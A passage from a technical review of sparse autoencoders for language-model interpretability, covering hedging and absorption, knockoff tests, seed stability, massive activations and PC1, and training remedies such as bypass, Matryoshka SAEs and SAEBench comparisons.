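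To measure hedging more generally, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to an SAE and trained it alongside an unchanged copy. They measured how much the difference between the two SAEs' original latents lay along the new latents, and subtracted the same quantity for random directions. Hedging was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. This method may overstate hedging somewhat, because training moves latents mostly along directions in which activations vary, and learned latents lie along those directions more than random ones do.

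L0 had only a minor effect on this score, which detects mixing that disappears when the SAE gets more latents. Extra latents don't help much if the SAE still can't use enough of them on each token, so the score may miss mixing caused by a low L0. The result therefore need not contradict *Sparse but Wrong*.

Absorption is the zero-error case, in which latent 1 switches off whenever feature 2 is present and latent 2 represents both features. For example, a latent for US cities might fire on every city except New York and Detroit, which have their own latents. The Detroit latent's decoder direction then contains both "US city" and "Detroit". An L1 penalty favors this arrangement too. In the two-feature example, absorption reduces the average total activation per token from 1.2 to 0.97 with no loss of accuracy. Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, while hedging gets worse as they get narrower,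 so changing the width can't fix both.

Hedging usually lowers $F$ because it leaves a feature without a latent, as in the fall from 1.89 to 1. Absorption moves activation from a general latent to specific ones, which can raise or lower $F$ depending on how common the specific features are. When feature 2 accompanies half of feature 1's occurrences, $F$ rises from 1.89 to 1.97. But if feature 1 is alone on 10% of tokens and both are active on 70%, almost all the activation moves to latent 2, and $F$ falls from 2.00 to 1.36.

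Hedging should also make a latent harder to describe, but the usual scores may not detect it. If a latent contains a little of a related feature, as with "rel" and CSS, its examples will still look consistent. A negative component is even harder to see. For example, a French poetry latent with a negative Harry Potter component makes words about Harry Potter less likely, so they won't appear among the ten tokens it promotes most.

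Absorption can make the specific latent look better than it is, since "fires on Detroit" is a simple and accurate description. The general latent's description, "fires on US cities", is wrong for Detroit, but an autointerp test with random passages will rarely catch the error because few of them mention Detroit. A causal test would make the error obvious, because switching off the US cities latent on a sentence about Detroit would do nothing, even though the model represents Detroit as a US city.

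### Variation spread over many directions

An L1 penalty can remove structure even if every decoder direction is correct. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for an activation with two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a simple cue, such as the word "wait", which often appears when a model reasons step by step. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning. It is random Gaussian variation spread evenly over $n$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1.

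Suppose the dictionary contains $\mathbf{v}_1$ and all $n$ other directions, at right angles to one another, and the SAE finds the best possible code, which may include negative values. The penalty then shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue is a single large coefficient, so it survives. The coefficients of $b\,\mathbf{g}$ have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$, so when $n$ is large, nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem limits how much of this part the code $\mathbf{z}_g$ can recover:

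$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{z}_g\|_2^2 \leq b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

For $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the exact shares of squared length that the code keeps are:

| Directions in the variation ($n$) | Variation kept | Cue kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 81% |
| 10 | 59% | 81% |
| 100 | 15% | 81% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 81% |

With $n = 400$, $F$ is about 350 with no penalty and about 9 with $\lambda = 0.2$, although the activations and the dictionary are the same. The effective rank of the activations would still reflect the 400 directions. In this case the FVU would also reveal the loss, because the variation makes up half of the activations' squared length.

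The loss depends on how thinly the variation is spread, not just on the number of directions. If each token used only one of the 400 directions at full strength, the penalty would leave 81% of its squared length, the same as for the cue. So the theorem shows that SAEs lose structure that isn't sparse in the dictionary's directions, not that they lose all high-dimensional structure. Nobody knows how much of a language model's reasoning is non-sparse in this way. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, since it describes ideal codes and not SAE training. They also prove a similar result for TopK.

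### Choosing latents by contrast

Their experiments examine how researchers select "reasoning features" after training an SAE. Studies often run the SAE on text with and without step-by-step reasoning, then select the latents whose activations differ most. Ma and colleagues did this by taking each latent's highest activation in each passage and calculating Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the top 100 latents and tested whether these tracked reasoning.

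The first test inserted a few of each candidate latent's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. For each of the rest, a language model wrote passages that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages until they no longer activated it. No candidate passed all the tests.

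The token result is strong evidence that contrastive ranking often selects latents that respond to style or vocabulary. The fact that no latent survived the tests is less informative, because a determined search for counterexamples would probably refute the descriptions of many ordinary latents too. The tests covered only latents that the ranking selected, so they don't rule out reasoning features elsewhere in the dictionary or spread across several latents.

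Ranking can also produce false positives by chance. Suppose none of an SAE's 16,384 latents has anything to do with reasoning, and a researcher compares 100 reasoning passages with 100 non-reasoning passages. If the group means are roughly normally distributed, the top 100 latents will all have a $d$ above about 0.35, and the best will reach about 0.55, conventionally a medium effect.

### Knockoff tests

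Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses the problem of chance with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every latent a fake competitor. The aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of selected latents that have no real association with the label. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent, generate a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, without using the labels.
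2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from the real and fake latents together.
3. Subtract the size of each fake latent's weight from the size of the real one's, which gives a score $W_j$.
4. Select the latents with $W_j \geq t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq 0.1$$

A latent with no association of its own is as likely to score lower than its copy as higher. The number of latents below $-t$ therefore estimates the number of false positives above $t$.

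Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled as positive or negative. The test covered the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and selected 129. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below the negative threshold.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the test can't show that. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, the classifier may use only one, and the other will fail the test. The paper also describes latents with strongly negative scores as misleading, although latents with no association will have some negative scores by chance. A target of 0.1 limits the average false share over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false.

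Even the average guarantee is only approximate here. The fake copies come from a Gaussian distribution, while real SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The classifier might therefore tell real latents from fake ones by the shape of their distributions. Repeating the test with randomly shuffled labels would show how many latents the test selects when none are related to the labels.

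Knockoffs also don't solve the problem that Ma and colleagues identified. A latent for "wait" would correctly pass a knockoff test for reasoning, because the word is more common in reasoning text. The test can't fix a mixed dictionary either. If a low L0 has spread one sentiment feature over dozens of latents, many of them may truly be associated with sentiment, but the number selected would still be a poor count of the model's sentiment features.

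## Do separately trained autoencoders give the same answer?

An SAE starts from random weights, so one way to check any measurement is to train the SAE again with a different random seed, using the same language model and data. If a latent matches a feature of the language model, it should also appear in other runs, but many latents do not.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Ghosh and colleagues later used the same test for strict matches.

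The sharing rate was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match slowly, and with nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Sharing fell as width or $k$ increased and rose with training time, which fits the effect of training data that Ghosh and colleagues found.

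Unmatched latents can still have good descriptions. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but a clear description does not mean that a second run would find the same latent.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so matches between those SAEs may overstate how well independently trained SAEs agree.

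### Different latents in the same subspace

An unmatched latent could be noise or one of several ways to divide up the same part of activation space. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. On average, about 75% did. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

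About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), and their descriptions were more often about word fragments. Switching off unstable latents harmed reconstruction and prediction much less than switching off stable ones, even when four times as many were switched off to make up for their lower firing rate.

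Taken together, though, the unstable latents of one run span much the same subspace as those of another. A synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues shows how runs can find the same subspace but divide it into different latents. They generated activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs from different seeds found the other 80 nearly every time, but the features in the plane had a recurrence rate of only about 25%.

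The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker because the subspace there is large. The unstable directions have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in a layer with 768 dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have found a mechanism that can cause instability but have not proved that it causes all of it.

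More training didn't remove the problem. The unstable share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The sparsity rule made a bigger difference:

| SAE | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 0.862 |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 0.902 |

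The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable latents and the worst reconstruction. Repeatable latents can also be wrong in the same way every time. In the example with two correlated features, an L1 penalty favors absorption, so every run could produce the same dictionary, with no latent for the second feature.

Agreement between runs does detect when a language model has no learned features. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although some latents still got high autointerp scores.

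### What a consistency score of 0.80 means

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Their consistency score pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one and averages the absolute cosine similarity over all $m$ pairs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\;\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j)\right|$$

TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language model activations, which Song and colleagues present as evidence that high consistency is attainable.

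This score conflicts less with a sharing rate of 30% or 42% than it seems to, because an average similarity and a share above a threshold are different quantities. If half the pairs match perfectly and the other half have a similarity of 0.6, the score is 0.80 and the sharing rate is 50%. Taking the absolute value can also raise the score, because two latents that point in opposite directions count as a perfect match even though they fire on different inputs.

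Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem. Two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents, if both reconstruct the data perfectly and no two different codes with $k$ active latents give the same activation. The data must also include a suitable set of examples. The theorem guarantees that a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples is enough, which for $m = 16{,}384$ latents and $k = 64$ is about $10^{363}$. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but SAEs for language models don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

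The theorem's synthetic test used 16 features in eight dimensions. TopK latents had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard L1 SAE. But 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the L1 SAE had learned almost nothing. Its failure isn't evidence that L1 training is inconsistent in general. Two studies of real language models, one by Paulo and Belrose and the other by Gerasimov and colleagues, found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK ones.

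### Can the counts agree when the latents don't?

The effective-feature count $F$ depends only on the sizes of the latents' shares, so two SAEs can have no latents in common and still give the same count. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and one SAE covers it with three latents 120 degrees apart. Another run could learn the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees. No latent in one SAE would then have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so the sharing rate would be zero, but $F$ would be 3 in both.

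The GPT-2 results suggest that unstable latents alone wouldn't change $F$ much. Their number and firing rate imply that they account for about 4.5% of all firings in the SAEs with $k = 64$. If they have the same share of total activation and the other latents alone give $F = 5{,}000$, including the unstable ones raises $F$ by at most about 14%. Replacing them with different latents that have similar shares would change $F$ less.

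A direct measurement of how much $F$ varies between SAEs on a language model would be better than this estimate. The seed studies above don't measure this because they compare latents' directions, and Bereska and colleagues' count for Pythia-70M comes from a single set of SAEs. Running several existing SAEs over the same text would be enough to measure the spread.

### Massive activations

The 14% estimate assumes that no small group of latents accounts for a large share of the activation. This can be badly wrong in the middle layers of some models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLPs produce them, and the tokens that carry them become attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention from later tokens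 regardless of the text.

These few tokens are so far from the rest that the first principal component (PC1) points towards them. In the middle layers of ten models, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on these layers from several seeds and ranked the latents by ablation, setting one at a time to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The average for top-ranked latents was between 43.5 and 48 in each of the five worst-affected models: GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models.

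The cause is that TopK leaves many equally good ways to reconstruct a single direction. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the PC1 direction and $\mathbf{u}$ any direction at right angles to it. Two latents that lean away from $\mathbf{v}$ by the same angle $\theta$ on opposite sides reconstruct it exactly:

$$\mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\mathbf{d}_+ + \mathbf{d}_-) = a\,\mathbf{v}$$

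At $\theta = 60°$, both latents fire at strength $a$ and their sideways parts cancel. Another run could use a $\mathbf{u}$ at right angles to the first. Its latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with these two, but its reconstruction would be just as good.

Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned latents tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents. At most 2.6% of the tiles had a match in another run. Some SAEs also had one or two latents pointing almost directly along PC1, and these recurred every time.

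The same example explains why tiles rank so high. Switching off $\mathbf{d}_-$ removes half of the reconstruction's PC1 part, but it also adds a component of $0.87a$ along $\mathbf{u}$, where there should be nothing. Because $a$ is huge, this added component can do a lot of damage. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the sideways part of each top latent, which leaves PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models, this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. Much of a tile's apparent importance therefore comes from the imbalance between latents that removing it creates.

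This does not necessarily contradict the finding that stable latents matter more in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random samples of latents rather than the top 50, and Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence over whole dictionaries. Massive activations probably had little influence on the GPT-2 result. The SAEs in that study explained only 89% of the variance, and they would probably have explained more if PC1 had accounted for 97% of it and they had reconstructed PC1 well.

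### Reconstruction scores that mostly measure PC1

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of fit. If $w_1$ is its share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported error is about $(1 - w_1)$ times the error on everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w_1$ is 99.89%, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

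How common this is depends on the text and preprocessing. Delisle and Tan trained on paragraphs of at most 128 tokens, which gives first tokens a lot of weight. For a published Pythia-160M SAE, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance with 128-token passages but 33% with 2,049-token passages, and the error outside PC1 fell from 8.1 to 1.5 times the reported error. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs are barely affected, with median error ratios between 1.02 and 1.05, but the median for the newer Gemma Scope 2 was 2.1.

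Measures that don't use an SAE have the same weakness. If PC1 has 97% of the variance in a 768-dimensional layer, the participation ratio can't exceed 1.07 and the effective rank can't exceed 1.41, however many dimensions the other 3% is spread across. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each passage cuts PC1's share from 97% to 4%, so that preprocessing choice alone could change these measures a lot.

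### A hypothetical count with one latent or 65

Delisle and Tan report tiles and matches but not $F$, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose the latents that reconstruct PC1 have half of the total activation, and the remaining latents on their own give $F = 5{,}000$. If $n$ latents share the PC1 half equally, the formula used earlier to add missing features to a count gives

$$F = 2\sqrt{5{,}000\,n}$$

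$F$ is about 141 when the dictionary has one latent for PC1 and about 1,140 when it has 65, even though the language model and the rest of the dictionary are the same.

The two values of $n$ are realistic. Across ten GPT-2 SAEs, the median number of tiles was 65, and it fell to one when Delisle and Tan started training with a latent pointing along PC1. The share of one half is an assumption. For a share $s$, 65 equal latents give a count $65^s$ times the count from one latent, so at a share of 10% the count would be 52% larger instead of eight times as large. Real tiles need more total activation than a single aligned latent, which would raise their share.

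Runs of the same design may well agree on $F$ if they all have about 65 tiles. Comparing two SAEs is riskier when training gave one of them a single latent for PC1 and the other dozens.

### Removing PC1 before training

The main remedy that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, takes PC1 out of the SAE's job:

1. Find the PC1 direction from the training activations.
2. Subtract each activation's component along that direction, and train the SAE on what is left.
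3. Add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model.

For an SAE that already exists, researchers can instead leave every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more out of the ranking. This removes at most 4% of live latents. Both approaches make the top 50 far more repeatable:

| Model | PC1 share of variance | Top-50 sharing, standard | With bypass | With aligned latents excluded |
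|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

Bypass also improved reconstruction, because a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1 when the input is a massive activation. The gain was large only for Qwen, where the error outside PC1 fell by 34% and the damage to the model's predictions fell by 44%. In the other models, that error fell by 0.8–4.9%.

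The evidence that the new top latents are more useful is mixed. Autointerp scores for the top 100 rose in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing barely changed. In one test, Delisle and Tan picked five of the top 50 latents and used them to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are". Latents picked using the standard ranking never switched the choice in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Those picked using Bypass switched it 7%, 38% and 2% of the time respectively, a substantial improvement only in Pythia-1.4B.

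Bypass doesn't solve seed instability in general either. The sharing rate over the whole dictionary fell from 47% to 44% in GPT-2 and rose from 48% to 61% in Qwen. Bypass is appealing for the count because $F$ no longer depends on how many latents reconstruct PC1. In the hypothetical example, both SAEs would give 5,000.

Setting latents to zero also caused part of the original problem. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's nonzero activations with other nonzero values of the same latent, top-50 sharing was 83% in standard GPT-2 SAEs but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Changing the ablation method therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself.

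### Penalising activation strength

The other remedy keeps PC1 in the data and adds a small L1 penalty, $\beta\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$, to the TopK loss. In the example with two tiles at 60 degrees, the tiles have a total activation of $2a$, while a single latent along PC1 has an activation of only $a$. The penalty therefore breaks the tie in favor of the aligned latent.

With $\beta = 0.3$, top-50 sharing across five GPT-2 SAEs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty had top-50 sharing of 95–100% in all eight models tested, which fits the same explanation.

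But with the penalty, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,307 per SAE, whereas the two-tile example would suggest that only one would remain for PC1. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now had a match in another run. This helps a ranking of latents but might not help a count. If those latents share PC1's activation more evenly than the original tiles did, $F$ could be repeatable but even more inflated.

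The penalty can also fail completely. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, also at $\beta = 0.3$, the median SAE had only 53 live latents, an L0 of 0.05 and an error outside PC1 of about 100%. That experiment clipped large gradients during training, but it isn't clear that this caused the failure. A value of $\beta$ may not carry over from one setting to another, so anyone using the penalty would need to check L0 and reconstruction at each setting.

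A third option is to start with one latent along PC1. In GPT-2, this raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%, but it also raised the error outside PC1 from 0.149 to 0.165 and reduced the number of live latents by about a quarter.

### Are dense latents real?

Removing PC1 would be a mistake if it discarded something the model uses. The same is true of removing dense latents more generally. These latents fire on more than 10% of tokens and have often looked like training artifacts, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that most of them represent something in the model.

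In their main test, they found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed it from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. So the density comes from the activations and not from the training procedure alone.

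Some dense latents have identifiable roles. Several track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or passage. One near the end of the model promotes tokens that begin with R, which make up 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most. Two others track how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is, and switching them off changes that uncertainty. Other roles are less certain. Some latents in the middle layers seem to represent the current topic, so their meaning changes from one text to the next. An autointerp description that assumes a fixed meaning would fail for these latents even if the model uses them.

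Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions and together cover one dimension. Such a pair inflates $F$ in the same way as a split feature, but the effect is tiny for most dense latents. For example, in an SAE with an L0 of 80, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens at average strength accounts for only about 0.4% of the total activation.

The defence of dense latents is compatible with the findings on massive activations. PC1 clearly affects the language model's predictions, since Delisle and Tan found that replacing it with its average raised Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with its average *at each token position* brought the loss back to 2.60, so PC1 in that model carries almost no information beyond position. In Qwen, replacing PC1 with its average at each position still left the loss at 4.44, compared with 2.58 normally,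 so PC1 carries more than positional information there.

A direction can therefore be real even though its division into latents is arbitrary. The retraining test of Sun and colleagues is evidence that the subspace is real, but it doesn't show that each latent within it would recur. It is sensible to count PC1 separately as one direction and calculate $F$ from the remaining latents.

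## Which training methods make the measurements less dependent on the autoencoder?

Removing PC1 deals with one cause of disagreement between SAEs. Other changes to training target shrinkage, dead latents, absorption or seed dependence in general. Researchers have mostly judged them by reconstruction, benchmark scores and agreement between runs. Bereska and colleagues published the effective-feature count $F$ in 2025, after many of these methods were in use. The newer papers don't report it either, so any benefit to $F$ is inferred from how a method works.

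### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty shrinks weak latents proportionally more than strong ones. A Gated SAE avoids this by computing two numbers for each latent. The latent is on if its gate value $g_i$ is positive, and a separate number sets its strength $z_i$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z})\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{g})\|_1 + \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{g}))\|_2^2$$

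The penalty shrinks the gate values, but the reconstruction uses $\mathbf{z}$, which has no penalty. An on/off decision has no useful gradient, so the last term trains the gate values to reconstruct the activation on their own, through a copy of the decoder that this term can't change. This requires a second reconstruction for every activation.

A JumpReLU SAE needs only one number and a learned threshold per latent, and its penalty depends on how many latents are active. A small change in a threshold usually leaves that count the same, so the penalty's exact gradient with respect to the threshold is almost always zero. Training instead estimates this gradient from activations in a narrow band around the threshold, and the band's width is an extra setting to choose.

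TopK and BatchTopK drop the penalty. P-annealing keeps a penalty but replaces $z_i$ with $z_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ towards zero during training. As $p$ falls, the penalty depends more on whether a latent is active and less on how strongly.

These methods should make $F$ less biased if the dictionary stays the same, but changing the sparsity rule usually changes the dictionary. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, latents were more repeatable with an L1 penalty than with JumpReLU or TopK. Removing the L1 penalty can therefore make $F$ more accurate but the latents less repeatable.

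Direct measurements are mostly lacking, but Sarkar and Deka measured causal counts and found that they grew slightly less with autoencoder width for TopK and JumpReLU than for ReLU. The right amount of growth is unknown, so this test can't show which activation function is best.

Karvonen and colleagues found that BatchTopK gave the best reconstruction below an L0 of 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and finally ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared, but p-annealing and ReLU still did worse than the others. There is now little reason to choose a Gated SAE for its reconstruction, since simpler designs do at least as well.

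### Dead latents

Large TopK SAEs usually have an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to learn. Let $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the part of the activation that the live latents miss. The SAE takes the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs and uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of that error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{e}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2$$

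The second term gives the dead latents a gradient even though they are never among the top $k$. Typically $\alpha$ is 1/32, so this term has little influence on the live latents.

Gao and colleagues combined this loss with a better initialization, so the large drop in dead latents that they reported isn't due to the loss alone. The loss can also fail, as in Wu and Zhu's SAE, where nearly all latents stayed inactive. The adaptive elastic net SAE revives latents by changing the penalty instead, but this makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

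A revived latent makes $F$ more accurate only if it represents a missing feature rather than nearly duplicating a live latent. Chaudhry and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-70M is the closest thing to a direct test. In it, firing rates implied an effective count more than three times as high for the elastic net as for TopK, but nobody knows which count is more accurate.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

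In an ordinary SAE, a general latent can stay off without any loss of accuracy when a more specific latent covers for it. A Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, discourages this by putting its latents in a fixed order and requiring the first few to work without the rest. In the notation of Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the loss is

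$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $M$ is a list of increasing sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. The early latents have to cover common, general features, and later ones can add detail.

The example with two correlated features shows how this works. Feature 1 is alone on 40% of tokens, and both features are active on another 40%. Take an SAE with two latents and $M = \{1, 2\}$. If each latent matches one feature, the full reconstruction is perfect, but latent 1 alone misses feature 2 on 40% of tokens, so the total loss is 0.4. With absorption, latent 1 switches off when both features are present. It then reconstructs nothing on those tokens, and the loss rises to 0.8. (If the latent for both features comes first, absorption gives 0.4 as well, which is a tie.)

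Another dictionary has a lower loss than either. Its latent 1 is rotated by 38° towards feature 2, and its latent 2 is at right angles to latent 1, pointing towards feature 1 and away from feature 2. The rotation makes latent 1 a better summary of all the tokens, and latent 2 corrects latent 1's error when feature 1 occurs alone. The total loss is 0.175, with the same L0 of 1.2 as the correct dictionary. $F$ falls from 1.89 to 1.69, and neither latent matches a feature.

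The nested loss therefore discourages absorption but can encourage hedging, because the smallest group of latents must reconstruct the input on its own, as a narrow SAE would. How much this matters depends on the group's size. Chanin and colleagues found substantial hedging in ordinary SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, so it could matter in large Matryoshka SAEs too.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of eight metrics in SAEBench, the benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues, among 65,000-latent SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40 to 200. The five metrics are absorption, sparse probing, causal editing, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation. Chanin later recommended against using the last two.

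The most relevant result is on absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues tested with first letters, for example by checking whether a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on some words that start with S. Widening the SAE from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every other design, but only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs. However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct somewhat less accurately and need extra computation because they produce several reconstructions. Above an L0 of 200, they often had no advantage.

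Reducing absorption doesn't predictably raise or lower $F$, because absorption itself can do either. SAEBench doesn't include $F$ or a causal count, so the benefit to both is inferred. The benefit is also inferred for subspace-aware SAEs, which reduced absorption too.

### Does better reconstruction improve the other measures?

In SAEBench, the broadest test of these methods, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs, three widths and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The designs rank differently depending on the metric, so better reconstruction at the same L0, which most papers proposing a new SAE report, is not enough to judge a design.

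SAEs that reconstruct better do not always do better on other measures. Gated SAEs reconstruct better than p-annealing SAEs but have more absorption. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best sparse probing scores of any design when the probe used one latent. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well than BatchTopK SAEs but have less absorption.

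The best L0 also depends on the metric. At higher L0, causal editing improved and absorption decreased, but lower L0 often helped human interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

SAEBench is less informative about semantic coherence because, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, its autointerp scores often fail to distinguish between autoencoder designs. The scores generally rose with width for every design, but splitting clear latents into more clear latents could also cause this.

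Latents can also keep changing after an SAE's scores level off, so stopping training then could produce a different dictionary than continuing would. Many SAEBench metrics showed most of their improvement in the first 50 million of 500 million training tokens. After 50 million tokens, fewer than 30% of the latents in Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs for the same language model strictly matched their final counterparts.

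### Aligned training

Ordinary training lets a latent's encoder row $\mathbf{e}_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ point in different directions. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) call the dot product $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ the alignment score. In published SAEs for three language models, most scores were near 1 or near 0. In one set of SAEs for Pythia, latents with higher alignment scores were more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE ($r = 0.65$) and had somewhat higher autointerp scores ($r = 0.32$).

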